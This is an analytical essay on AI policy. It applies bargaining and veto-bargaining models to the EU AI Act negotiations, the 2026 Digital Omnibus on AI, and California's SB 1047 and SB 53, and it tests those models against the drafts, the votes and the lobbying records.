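On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology, asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and opposed a two-tier approach. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's size, intended uses, limits, biases and security testing. Sanctions could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation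 period, and only after an impact assessment. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, dismissed the proposal as lofty principles with no external check. This is slightly overstated, because the paper allowed for a governance body that could check the model cards, though that body would have had no penalties to impose at first.

The Commission offered its own compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers but softened the duties and left out sanctions. Kohn and van Neerven report that this text became the new basis for the talks. The Commission's influence here must have been informal, since Crombez's model gives it no formal power so late in the process.

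On 27 November the presidency told the Parliament's negotiators that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Parliament would accept a code if it came with basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for those that posed systemic risks.

### Eight days of drafting

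Two drafts show how much the text changed after that. The Spanish presidency sent the first to the governments' ambassadors on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The second is a version of the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) from 6 December, the day the final trilogue began.

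| Provision | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Threshold for market reach | 10,000 business users | No fixed number |
| Model evaluation | Duty for all models | Duty for systemic-risk models |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) | Provider documents any it does | Duty for systemic-risk models |
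| Energy use | No reporting duty | Reporting duty for systemic-risk models |
| Open-source models | No exemption | Exempt from most duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| How the Commission updates the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The text moved towards the Parliament on testing, energy use and delegated acts. Either the Parliament or the Council can reject a delegated act, whereas implementing acts give national governments more say. The presidency wrote in its note that it intended to insist on implementing acts, but it also asked the ambassadors where they could do without them and whether they could accept provisions on energy use and an open-source exemption. The presidency was therefore preparing concessions while still telling the Parliament that it would go no further than codes.

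The lower computing threshold mattered too. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If those estimates are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have excluded the model behind the best version of ChatGPT, which Tudorache had promised to cover.

Codes remained from the three-state paper, but with a different function. Under the December draft, a provider could follow a code of practice to show that it met its legal duties, and a provider that did not had to satisfy the Commission by other means. If no adequate code was ready in time, the Commission could set the rules itself. This changed the reversion point for the companies that would help write the code, so they could no longer expect to avoid detailed rules by failing to agree on any.

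### The result, issue by issue

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose models by the morning of 7 December, after 22 hours of talks. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations. The negotiators did not settle the dispute over police powers until 8 December. The table compares the result with the Council's position of December 2022, the Parliament's of June 2023 and the three-state paper. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes the Parliament's position on biometric identification (recognising people from their faces or other physical traits).

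| Issue | Council | Parliament | Three-state paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | All foundation models | All foundation models, without tiers | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk |
| Computing threshold | None | None | None | 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties or codes | Duties, with details to follow | Duties in the Act | Codes, with compulsory model cards | Duties in the Act, with codes as a way to comply |
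| Sanctions | The Act's general penalties | The Act's general penalties | None at first | Fines |
| Biometric identification by police | Allowed for some purposes | Ban on live use; later use only for serious crimes, with a judge's approval | Not covered | Restricted, with several exceptions |

The final rules for foundation models are stricter than the three governments wanted and narrower than the Parliament's mandate. Almost any compromise would fit that description, so it is weak evidence for the simple averaging models that have predicted other EU laws well. Calculating a midpoint would require putting numbers on the distance between a code and a duty, or between a duty on all models and a duty on a few.

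The Nash bargain with linear losses gives a sharper prediction, because it favours whichever side is closer to the reversion point, the outcome if talks fail. The EU had no law on foundation models, so the Council was closer and should have got its ideal law. If the Council wanted only codes, as the presidency said on 27 November, the prediction failed. But the presidency may have been speaking for three governments whose consent it did not strictly need.

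### Could three governments block the Act?

In 2023 Germany had about 84 million inhabitants, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, together 47% of the EU's population. That was far above the 35% needed to block a law, but blocking also required four states. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) described the three as able to form a blocking minority, while Akin Gump's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* correctly noted that they needed a fourth member. Any other state, even one as small as Malta, could have completed the minority just by abstaining.

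If France, Germany and Italy were the governments least willing to regulate models, the next most reluctant government was the pivot, because three states were not enough to block the law. The following example uses invented numbers, and no published study supports this application to the Act. Suppose the three governments were at 2 on a scale of strictness, the fourth at 6, the Parliament at 8 and the reversion point at 0. The Nash bargain with linear losses then gives a law at 6. If three states had been enough to block, it would have given a law at 2.

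The December 2023 deal looks more like the law at 6, but the resemblance is not proof. An equal compromise between the three governments at 2 and the Parliament at 8 would give 5, and nobody can measure the Act's strictness well enough to tell 5 from 6.

The evidence on where the fourth government stood is also mixed. In mid-November, Mangin wrote in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that "several" states, including France and Germany, opposed the tiers. By late January, according to Pinsent Masons, an unnamed EU official had told Politico that other governments did not share the views of the three. Either some reluctant governments had changed their minds, or they had never felt strongly enough to vote no.

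PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* suggested that Austria could be the fourth government in a blocking minority. But Austria was worried about data protection and how much freedom the Act gave the police, so it wanted a stricter law on those issues. When a bill covers several issues, governments that dislike it for opposite reasons can block it together if each prefers no law to the bill.

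### A trade over police powers?

The Parliament may have won duties on foundation models by conceding on police powers. Tudorache told IAPP in November that the disputes over models, law enforcement and governance were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve them in parallel. During the December talks, the Council pressed members of the Parliament to accept a law enforcement package that was "extremely close to the Council position" (IAPP, 2023). Both sides could gain from this trade if the Parliament cared more about models and the Council more about policing.

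Separate bargains on policing and general-purpose models could have produced much the same result as a trade between them. The EU had no ban on live biometric identification, so if negotiations had failed, each government would have remained free to decide whether its police could use it. This reversion point was already close to what some governments wanted, and those governments apparently far outnumbered the opponents of rules for models. The Council's pivot would then have wanted few limits on the police but could have accepted duties on model developers.

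The negotiators reached their provisional deal on models first, but that does not settle whether they traded concessions on models for concessions on police powers. The Parliament could still have refused the whole Act over police powers, and the Council could have reopened the terms on models. Minutes or drafts that tied one concession to the other would be better evidence.

### What no deal meant

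If the talks failed, there would legally be no AI Act, but the negotiators expected to resume them after the European elections of June 2024, at least a year later. Spain's presidency would end in December, and Belgium would then have only a few weeks to finish, since the last workable date for an agreement was around February, according to Kohn and van Neerven. A lawyer quoted by IAPP pointed out that after that, the talks would restart under a Hungarian presidency, with new commissioners and perhaps a very different Parliament.

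Each side therefore had to weigh a deal against its continuation value, what it could expect if negotiations went on. The Parliament's negotiators had a mandate that 499 members had supported, and they could not count on the next Parliament to renew it. Spain wanted to finish within its term. France, Germany and Italy might have got weaker rules on models by waiting, but they had written that they welcomed the Commission's proposal "from the beginning", and a year's delay would have postponed everything they liked in it.

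The deadline alone cannot explain the outcome, because the Parliament did better on models than on policing. If the deadline had hurt the Parliament most, the Parliament should have conceded on every issue. The deadline may still explain why the text changed so much by 6 December after changing so little between 27 and 28 November.

### Why the three voted yes

The three governments kept objecting after the December deal. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said on 27 December that the rules on large models put smaller companies at a disadvantage, and President Emmanuel Macron said it was not a good idea to regulate AI more than other countries did. Mangin reports in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* that France led attempts to change the text in January. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for Euractiv, reports that the Belgian presidency responded with a take-it-or-leave-it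 choice and refused to delay the vote.

That choice helps explain the yes votes. In the example above, a government at 2 is two points worse off with rules at 6 than with no rules on models. It will still accept the Act if the rest of the Act is worth more than two points to it. In November, an objection could still change the text, so the same government had reason to object to rules it would later vote for.

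Germany's decision on 30 January also removed most of the remaining threat. France and Italy have about 28% of the EU's population. With Austria and Slovakia, which both put concerns on record, they would have had less than 32%, short of the 35% needed to block the Act. France would have had to win over a larger state such as Poland or Spain. A French vote against the Act would probably have affected only France's relations with its partners.

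Each government also had its own reasons. Bertuzzi writes that Wissing, a liberal, was isolated within his coalition. In France, the economy ministry opposed the text, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders, and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for police. Italy had no leading AI company to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic. A model that gives each government a single ideal point leaves out these internal disputes, although a shift in the balance between two ministries could change a government's vote.

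French and German officials said they had obtained concessions. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence* quotes Wissing's claim to have secured improvements for smaller companies. According to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, Wissing's spokesman also said that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France obtained regular updates of the computing threshold and a recital on business secrets (a recital is an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own).

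These gains look small. The draft of 6 December already let the Commission change the threshold and protected trade secrets, and Agence Europe's source said there had been few late changes to the text. France may have cared more about how the Act would be implemented. The Commission still had about 20 pieces of secondary legislation to write, and national experts would make up a significant part of the AI Office's staff. A government that expects to influence the threshold later has less reason to reject the Act over where the threshold starts.

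### ChatGPT and lobbying

Bargaining models take the players' preferences as given, so they cannot explain where those preferences came from. One possible source is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, days before the governments adopted their joint position. The debate had started earlier, since Slovenia's presidency drafted an article on general-purpose AI in 2021 and members of the Parliament were discussing the subject by the summer of 2022. ChatGPT better explains why the Parliament turned from systems to models. Tudorache said that the Parliament added its rules because such models became important only after the Commission's proposal.

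Another explanation is lobbying. *Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, draws on lobbying records and documents obtained from the Swedish government. It counts 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 of them with industry. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the negotiators' four-column format, with its preferred wording in the last column. Microsoft sent them a paper on a tiered approach four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering one.

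These records are good evidence of access, but they don't establish influence. Before the December deal, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing much-needed requirements for foundation models. The companies got only some of what they wanted in the deal. The Act contains a computing threshold, although Google (2023) had called such thresholds unsuitable. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed rules on disclosing copyrighted training data, but the Act requires providers to publish a summary of what they trained on. However, the Act includes the code of practice that Google had asked for, and the list of duties in the December draft omits the independent audits that Spain had proposed in November.

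National companies may have had more effect than American ones. Foo, reporting for Reuters, cites sources who said that Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied their governments. These governments' opposition to tiers is odd, though, because the upper tier would at first have covered mostly American developers. The governments may have expected their own companies to reach that tier before long. France's later interest in updating the threshold is consistent with that.

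Most academic work on how the Act was made has not aimed to test such explanations against each other. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, interprets the law as a "realpolitik compromise" between protecting fundamental rights and gaining the benefits of AI. *Defining the Future* reconstructs the legislative process to assess how well the Act protects rights while leaving room for innovation. Palmiotto's finding that the Council had the most influence over the rules on law enforcement is closer to a bargaining result and agrees with the table above. A proper test would need data on every government's position on each issue before the talks began, like the data that researchers on the Decision-making in the European Union project collected for earlier laws.

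### Did the governments change their minds?

The events of November 2023 are hard to explain with any model that assumes fixed preferences. Agence Europe called the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy a U-turn. If the three states had opposed duties on foundation models all along, they could have said so before the Council presidency negotiated a tiered system of such duties.

One reply is that the three governments had never accepted such duties. The joint position of December 2022 covered general-purpose systems with high-risk uses, and the three governments still supported regulating those systems in their paper. Spain's negotiators, not the 27 governments, reached the understanding of 24 October. On this account, the Spanish presidency went further than the three governments would accept, and the breakdown revealed positions they already held. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports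 that the French government had found the proposed duties too strict, and that Cédric O, a former French minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped to organise an open letter from 150 companies opposing the duties.

But the governments' interests had changed as well. Mistral did not exist until May 2023, and it raised €105 million within four weeks. Aleph Alpha raised $500 million later that year. France had extended the draft Act to more general-purpose systems during its presidency in 2022, when it had no such company to protect. The three governments may also have asked for less regulation than they would have been content with, to pull the compromise in their direction.

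A modeller can handle a change of preferences by re-estimating each government's ideal point as of November 2023. The model may then explain the December deal, but the modeller can no longer claim that it predicted the breakdown. French and German position papers from before May 2023 could help decide between the accounts if they show whether either government already objected to duties on the AI models themselves.

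## Why are some deals immediate and others delayed?

The basic bargaining models imply that legislators should never need a second meeting. In Baron and Ferejohn's closed-rule game, the first proposal always passes. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) states that models of this type typically predict immediate agreement whenever delay is wasteful, regardless of the voting rule or the number of players. Yet the AI Act took more than three years, and its negotiators walked out of at least one meeting.

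The prediction follows from arithmetic. Suppose that legislators have a sum of 1 to divide and that δ is 0.9. If they don't agree today, together they can expect at most 0.9 in today's terms, so the proposer can give everyone as much as they expect from waiting and still have at least 0.1 left over. Amendments cause some delay under an open rule, but to explain delay under a closed rule, theorists have to change their assumptions about what the players know, what they have promised, how large the sum will be, or what they believe about the future.

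### Signals and promises

Even a government that badly needs a law has a reason to say it can manage without it, because others may then offer it more. Nobody therefore believes this claim, even when it is true, and waiting is more convincing. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) let players choose how long to wait between offers, and found equilibria in which players use delay to show that their position is strong.

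Suppose that a government can win a concession worth 6 points if the others believe it doesn't need the law. A government that doesn't need the law loses 1 point for each month of delay, while one that does loses 3. Over three months, the first loses 3 points and the second loses 9. Only the first gains by waiting that long for the concession, so the others can believe that a government that waits three months doesn't need the law. Admati and Perry find that this kind of delay can persist even if players can exchange offers almost instantly, since the signal only works if the government loses something by sending it.

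In these models, delay is possible but not certain. A government that needs the law settles at once, so two negotiations that look alike from outside can take very different amounts of time.

Negotiators can also deliberately limit their own ability to make concessions. Thomas Schelling described in 1956 how governments make statements that turn public opinion against conceding anything, or send delegates with narrow mandates that everyone can see. If only one side does this, the other has to give way, but if both do, there may be no deal.

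Miettinen and Vanberg add such commitments to Baron and Ferejohn's model. Before each round, every player may announce the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement then holds or fails by chance. New information might, for example, give the player an excuse to retreat. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which players demand so much that they can agree only if at most one announcement holds. If each announcement has a 50% chance of holding, three players reach a deal in 50% of rounds and five players in only 19%. Under any other voting rule, even one that requires all votes but one, the delay disappears because the proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so players compete to demand less.

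EU lawmaking combines the two situations. Governments in the Council can usually outvote a colleague who refuses to compromise, but a deal between the Parliament and the Council in effect requires unanimity, and each arrives with a mandate. Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that two negotiators can also reach deadlock by making aggressive commitments, even when those commitments are unlikely to hold. This theory implies that deadlock is more likely in the trilogue, where the Parliament and the Council negotiate, than among the governments. Tax laws are an exception because they need every government's consent, and the Commission complained in 2019 that this requirement had blocked important proposals for years.

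### Waiting for a larger gain

Players can all gain by delaying a deal if the sum they are dividing is likely to grow enough. Merlo and Wilson (1995) model this in *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, where the sum changes at random from one round to the next. Legislators may also gain by waiting if they expect to understand a technology better in a year and the harm they allow in the meantime is small.

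Whether bargainers wait can depend on the voting rule. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) gave groups of three people $24 to divide. If a group failed to agree, there was a 20% chance the game would end and everyone would get nothing. Otherwise a new round began with a budget of either $24 or a larger amount, with equal probability. In one version the larger amount was $48, so a group that held out for it could expect $32 on average.

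The theory predicts that groups will wait under unanimity, because no division of $24 can satisfy three people who expect $32 between them. Under majority rule, it predicts that they will settle immediately. If everyone expects later groups to accept any budget, another round is worth $9.60 to each member. The proposer can buy one vote for $9.60 and keep $14.40, which is more than he or she could expect by waiting, and the loss falls on the third member, who gets nothing.

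| Larger budget | Voting rule | Predicted delay in first round | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | Majority | 0% | 52% |
| $48 | Unanimity | 100% | 83% |
| $96 | Majority | 100% | 76% |
| $96 | Unanimity | 100% | 96% |

Groups under majority rule did settle early more often than unanimity groups, but in the $48 version they waited far more than predicted. Agranov and colleagues attribute this waiting to people sharing more equally than the theory assumes, which made members less likely to be excluded if they waited. Early settlement was expensive when the larger budget was $96, with majority groups earning $47 on average and unanimity groups $56. In the $48 version the two rules produced almost the same earnings, partly because the unanimity groups had bad luck with the 20% draws.

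### When both sides expect to win

Two parties can fail to agree because each is optimistic about its chance of proposing in the next round. Suppose they have 1 to divide, δ is 0.9, and whoever proposes in the next and final round will take everything. One party thinks it has a 0.6 chance of proposing, so it demands 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 today. The other thinks its own chance is 0.7, so it demands 0.63. These demands total 1.17, so the parties can't make a deal today, even though both know that delay will waste a tenth of the sum. If they agreed on any set of odds, their demands would total 0.9, which would leave room for a deal.

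In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz traces this reasoning to models of lawsuits from the early 1970s, in which plaintiffs and defendants go to court because both expect to win. He then shows that whether the reasoning holds depends on how soon the game ends. One example is a game with four rounds and δ = 0.7, in which each party is always certain that it will make every remaining offer. This game can be solved by working backwards from the end.

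- In round 4, the proposer takes everything.
- In round 3, each party expects to take everything in the next round, which is worth 0.7 now, so they cannot agree.
- In round 2, both know that round 3 will fail. Taking everything in round 4 is worth only 0.49 to each, so they can agree, and the proposer keeps 0.51.
- In round 1, each expects to be the one who gets 0.51, but that is worth only 0.36 a round earlier. They settle immediately.

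Yildiz proves that if two parties remain optimistic for long enough, they agree at once. They know their optimism will go on blocking deals, so waiting is less attractive. Excessive optimism alone therefore doesn't explain a long negotiation.

Ali (2006) found that steady optimism can cause delay even in a long game if there are three or more players. When δ is 0.9, three players will delay if each puts its own chance of proposing at 75%. But the loss from this delay becomes very small when players can make offers frequently.

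Optimism causes more serious delay if the parties expect to learn who is stronger. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) explains that each party then waits for the evidence to convince the other, and they can lose about 17% of the sum at stake before they settle. For example, a government that expects an economic study to support its view of an audit rule may prefer to wait for its release.

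### Deadlines and elections

A deadline can also lead optimistic parties to delay agreement. If no deal is possible afterwards, the last proposer can demand nearly everything, so parties that disagree about who will be stronger on the last day also disagree widely about what each would get by waiting. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, give an example in which both parties expect to have three-quarters of the bargaining power at the deadline. If a dollar then is worth more than two-thirds of a dollar today, each expects waiting to be worth more than half of what they could divide today, and no earlier division can satisfy both.

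Last-minute deals are common. In 2011 American party leaders agreed to raise the debt ceiling on 31 July, three days before the Treasury would have faced default, and in 2012 they settled a tax dispute late on New Year's Eve. Yildiz notes that experimenters have seen the same pattern in the laboratory, citing Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988). Optimism may explain the pattern, but a party that wants to look strong would also hold out as long as it could. Simsek and Yildiz predict that the deadline effect will be stronger when the parties know exactly when the deadline will fall.

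An election can work like a deadline because it settles who will have the stronger position for the next several years. Simsek and Yildiz cite David Mayhew's finding that between 1947 and 1990 Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. They also mention that House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts in late 1999, after President Clinton vetoed their first proposal. The party won the presidency in 2000 and passed a much larger cut in 2001.

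*A theory of political gridlock* (Ortner, 2017) explains the same pattern without optimism, by assuming that deals can change how people vote. Suppose winning an election is worth 10 points to a party. A more favourable text on AI would be worth 0.1 points to it, but would reduce its chance of winning by two percentage points, a loss of 0.2 points. The other party can't get the first party's consent by offering a better text, because each improvement would make the first party worse off. Ortner finds that such deadlock occurs only when an election is near and the policies a party likes lose it votes. Deadlock is more likely when the parties are about equally popular.

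A change of proposer that everyone foresees need not prevent a deal, but the majority must concede more to win the opposition's votes. Suppose the majority needs the opposition's consent, one final round remains, and δ is 0.9. If the opposition is certain to propose in that round, it demands 0.9 today. At even odds it demands 0.45, and if it has no chance of proposing, it will settle for almost nothing. The majority can meet any of these demands, because even the highest leaves it 0.1. A party that expects to lose seats, as the president's party often does in US midterm elections, therefore gets better terms if it negotiates early. Simsek and Yildiz similarly find that the party in power gets its best terms just after an election and has to compromise more as the next one approaches.

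### Laws that are hard to undo

Legislators may also reject a law they want now because they would be unable to repeal it later. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), among others, study bargaining in which today's law becomes the next reversion point.

Two veto players, Cautious and Strict, are bargaining over a law on AI testing that now stands at 2 on a scale of strictness. After a serious accident, Cautious wants a law at 5 this year but expects to want 2 again in the following two years. Strict wants 8 this year and 5 later. Both would be better off this year with a law at 5, but Strict would then veto any weakening of it. If each player's yearly loss equals the distance between the law and the law it wants, Cautious would gain 3 points this year and lose 3 in each of the next two, so it votes no. A smaller permanent change would not help, because Cautious would still lose twice as much later as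 it gained now.

A sunset clause solves this problem. If the law at 5 expires after a year and the old rule returns, Cautious gains 3 points and loses nothing. Strict would prefer a permanent law but also gains 3 points, so both vote yes. The drawback is that whoever writes the bill at renewal can ask for much more, as Romer and Rosenthal warned.

The same reasoning suggests that legislators will find it easier to postpone a duty than to abolish it. If they postpone it to a fixed date, the duty returns without another vote and its supporters can veto any further delay, whereas supporters of an abolished duty need a new majority to bring it back.

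### How the Digital Omnibus met its deadline

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. If negotiators failed to agree, the duties would still start on the original date, so most of them preferred almost any postponement to no deal.

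The Parliament and the Council had little trouble agreeing on the main question, which was how long to delay the duties. Mondaq (2026) reports that both had already adopted similar dates in their negotiating positions in March. The final text postpones the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It moves the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

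The dispute was over whether AI in those products should stay under the Act. It covered twelve product sectors, including machinery, toys and medical devices, each of which already had its own safety law. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the Parliament wanted to remove all twelve and let the Commission add AI requirements to the sectoral laws later. Most governments opposed this, but Germany supported it, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission.

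Part of Merz's coalition opposed the change. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the day before the trilogue of 28 April, the Social Democrats in the German parliament wrote to urge their European colleagues to oppose it. The trilogue failed after hours of talks, mainly over machinery and medical devices, and the negotiators left without setting a date for the next one.

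The negotiators met again nine days later and reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. In the meantime, Germany had won the support of France and Italy, and the Council had softened its mandate. As in 2023, the three countries could have blocked a deal with the help of any fourth government. Even so, the deal removed only machinery from the Act's framework, and the Commission must write AI requirements for machinery before August 2028. For the other eleven sectors, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify how the Act's requirements fit with existing product checks.

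The breakdown and quick recovery fit more than one theory. Both sides arrived with incompatible mandates, and a deal became possible when the Council relaxed its own, which fits an explanation based on commitments. Optimism may also have contributed. Caroli writes that the Parliament's left expected the Commission and the governments to resist the exemption until the right gave way. The right could hope that Merz would win over more governments, and he did. Hidden information is harder to detect from outside, but the failed trilogue may have convinced some governments that the Parliament's centre-right was serious.

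The deal also came close to the last possible moment. It took 81 days to turn the agreement of 7 May into a law in force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. If the lawyers, translators and voting members could not have worked any faster, an agreement after 13 May would have been too late.

No published study applies a bargaining model to the Omnibus, but the number of exempted sectors allows a rough comparison. Without a deal, no sector would have left the Act. The Parliament wanted to remove twelve, and most governments few or none. An equal compromise would have removed about six. The Nash bargain with linear losses favours the institution nearer the reversion point, here the Council, so it predicts a result close to the actual one. But the count treats all sectors alike, and machinery is probably worth far more to German industry than lifts or toys.

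The Parliament's centre-right was in a weak position because it cared so much about relief for industry. If it had let the talks collapse, many companies, including users of hiring and education software, would have faced the high-risk duties in August. Its threat to do so was still credible because the duties for the disputed products would not have started until 2027, so their manufacturers could have waited through another year of negotiations.

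The difference between postponing duties and removing them may also have mattered. Governments that supported the Act could accept later dates because the duties would return automatically. Legal 500 points out that the new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready. An exemption, by contrast, had no end date, and some critics think even the narrow one could grow. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reports that the text apparently lets the Commission remove more AI systems from the Act without a new law, and that the European consumer organisation BEUC thinks the machinery rule weakens consumer protection.

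The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. It bans AI systems that create intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudifiers", and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but demand for it arose after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made millions of sexual deepfakes within days in early 2026. From 2 December 2026, the ban also covers general image generators if such misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not taken adequate precautions.

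Caroli describes the ban as the left's main gain, for which it made concessions to the right on help for industry. This looks like a trade between groups with different priorities. But many governments also wanted a ban, so the left may have conceded this for something it would have got anyway.

### Why the original Act took five times as long

The Omnibus took about 8 months from proposal to entry into force, compared with about 39 for the original Act, from April 2021 to August 2024. The table divides both periods into stages, in rounded months, and counts negotiations between the institutions from the Parliament's mandate.

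| Stage | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Parliament's mandate | 26 | 4 |
| Mandate to provisional agreement | 6 | 1.5 |
| Agreement to entry into force | 8 | 2.5 |

Most of the difference in timing arose before the Parliament and the Council began to negotiate. Models of the final bargain explain little of this earlier stage, when committees, party groups and governments had to work out what they wanted. For the AI Act, they also had to add rules for general-purpose AI models.

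The deadline is only one possible reason for the Omnibus's speed. The Omnibus amended an existing law and left its core requirements unchanged, whereas the Act created a new regulatory system. The Parliament and the Council also agreed early on the Omnibus's main change. During negotiations on the original Act, they still disagreed widely about foundation models and police powers six months after the Parliament adopted its mandate. Separating these causes would require comparing many EU laws, not just two, and accounting for each law's length and how controversial it was.

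The Data Omnibus, which the Commission proposed as part of the same effort to simplify digital rules, is a better comparison. It would relax data protection law, for instance by making it easier to train AI on personal data. Caroli expects it to move more slowly because no deadline is near. Slower progress would support the deadline explanation, although data protection may also be more controversial than new dates for high-risk duties.

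The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's duties for general-purpose models or the date in August 2026 from which the Commission could fine their providers. An approaching date was therefore not enough to secure a postponement. Providers of these models already had a code of practice to follow, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards.

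## Why did some US states legislate on frontier AI before Congress?

In California, New York and Illinois, Democrats control both legislative chambers and the governorship, and none of their chambers has the US Senate's 60-vote rule. A frontier-AI bill therefore needs only ordinary majorities and the governor's signature. But California's governor vetoed the first such bill to reach him, and in Utah, where Republicans control both chambers and the governorship, a bill failed without a final vote.

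To compare the two obstacles that Congress adds, suppose a chamber's members have ideal points spread evenly from 0 to 10 on the scale of strictness, and there is no law yet, so the status quo is 0. Under simple majority, the pivotal member is at 5 and accepts anything up to 10. If 60% of members must agree, the pivotal member is at 4 and accepts anything up to 8. An executive at 1, whose veto the chamber can't override, would lower the limit to 2. Shared party control may therefore help a state pass a law more than the absence of a 60-vote rule, because a governor from the majority's party is less likely to be at 1.

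### Why governors veto bills

A legislature that knows exactly what the governor will accept has no reason to pass a bill he will veto, so it weakens the bill in advance. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, conclude that how often an executive uses a veto is not a measure of its strength. They review models of the US presidency, but the reasoning also applies to governors.

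In these models, vetoes happen when the legislature is unsure of the executive's ideal point. One of Cameron and McCarty's examples can be rescaled to run from 0, meaning no law, to 10, the law the legislature wants. The governor is either a moderate at 6 or a sceptic at 2.5, and each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. A moderate would sign a law at 10, while a sceptic would sign nothing above 5. The legislature can pass 5 and lose 5 points for certain, or pass 10 and lose 10 points if the governor is a sceptic. With only one attempt, it passes 10 and risks a veto if it thinks the governor is less than 50% likely to be a sceptic.

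A legislature has more reason to risk a veto if it can try again. In Charles Cameron's model of sequential veto bargaining, the legislature can pass 10 first and return with 5 after a veto. If there is a 60% chance that the bill dies after a veto because its backers run out of time or interest, the legislature will start with 10 as long as the chance of facing a sceptic is below 62.5%.

The moderate governor may be tempted to pretend to be a sceptic. If he signs the first bill, he loses 4 points. If he vetoes it, there is a 40% chance that a weaker bill comes back and he loses only 1, and a 60% chance that no bill does and he loses 6, so he also loses 4 on average. If a weaker bill were any more likely to come back, he would veto the first one, even though he prefers it to no law.

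Matthews showed in 1989 that the legislature can't simply take the governor's word for what he would sign. The moderate would rather have a law at 5 than at 10, so he would also claim to be a sceptic. A governor at 9 would not, because he prefers 10 to 5. The legislature can therefore learn from a veto threat that the governor isn't a close ally, but not how far away he is. It may concede more after a threat, and the threat is sometimes a bluff.

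Two further models fit states under one party less well. In McCarty's model, the executive vetoes early bills to look tougher in later negotiations. McCarty expects this only when the executive and the legislature are far apart on policy, and his data on presidents show the pattern only under divided government. In a model by Groseclose and McCarty, the legislature wants a veto to show voters that the executive is extreme. Legislators have little to gain from that when the executive leads their own party.

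Cameron's tests on post-war presidents strongly support the models of threats and repeated bargaining. However, Gilmour found that newspapers had predicted most of the vetoes he studied, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which uncertainty causes vetoes.

### California's second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

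| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Computing power and a training cost above $100 million | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Put safeguards against catastrophic harm in place, and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
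| Liability | The attorney general could sue over harm from a violation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, with no new liability for harm |

No published study applies veto bargaining to these bills, but the sequence resembles the model's, with a strong bill followed by a veto, a weaker bill and a signature. Newsom (2024) invited another attempt in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and writing that "safety protocols must be adopted".

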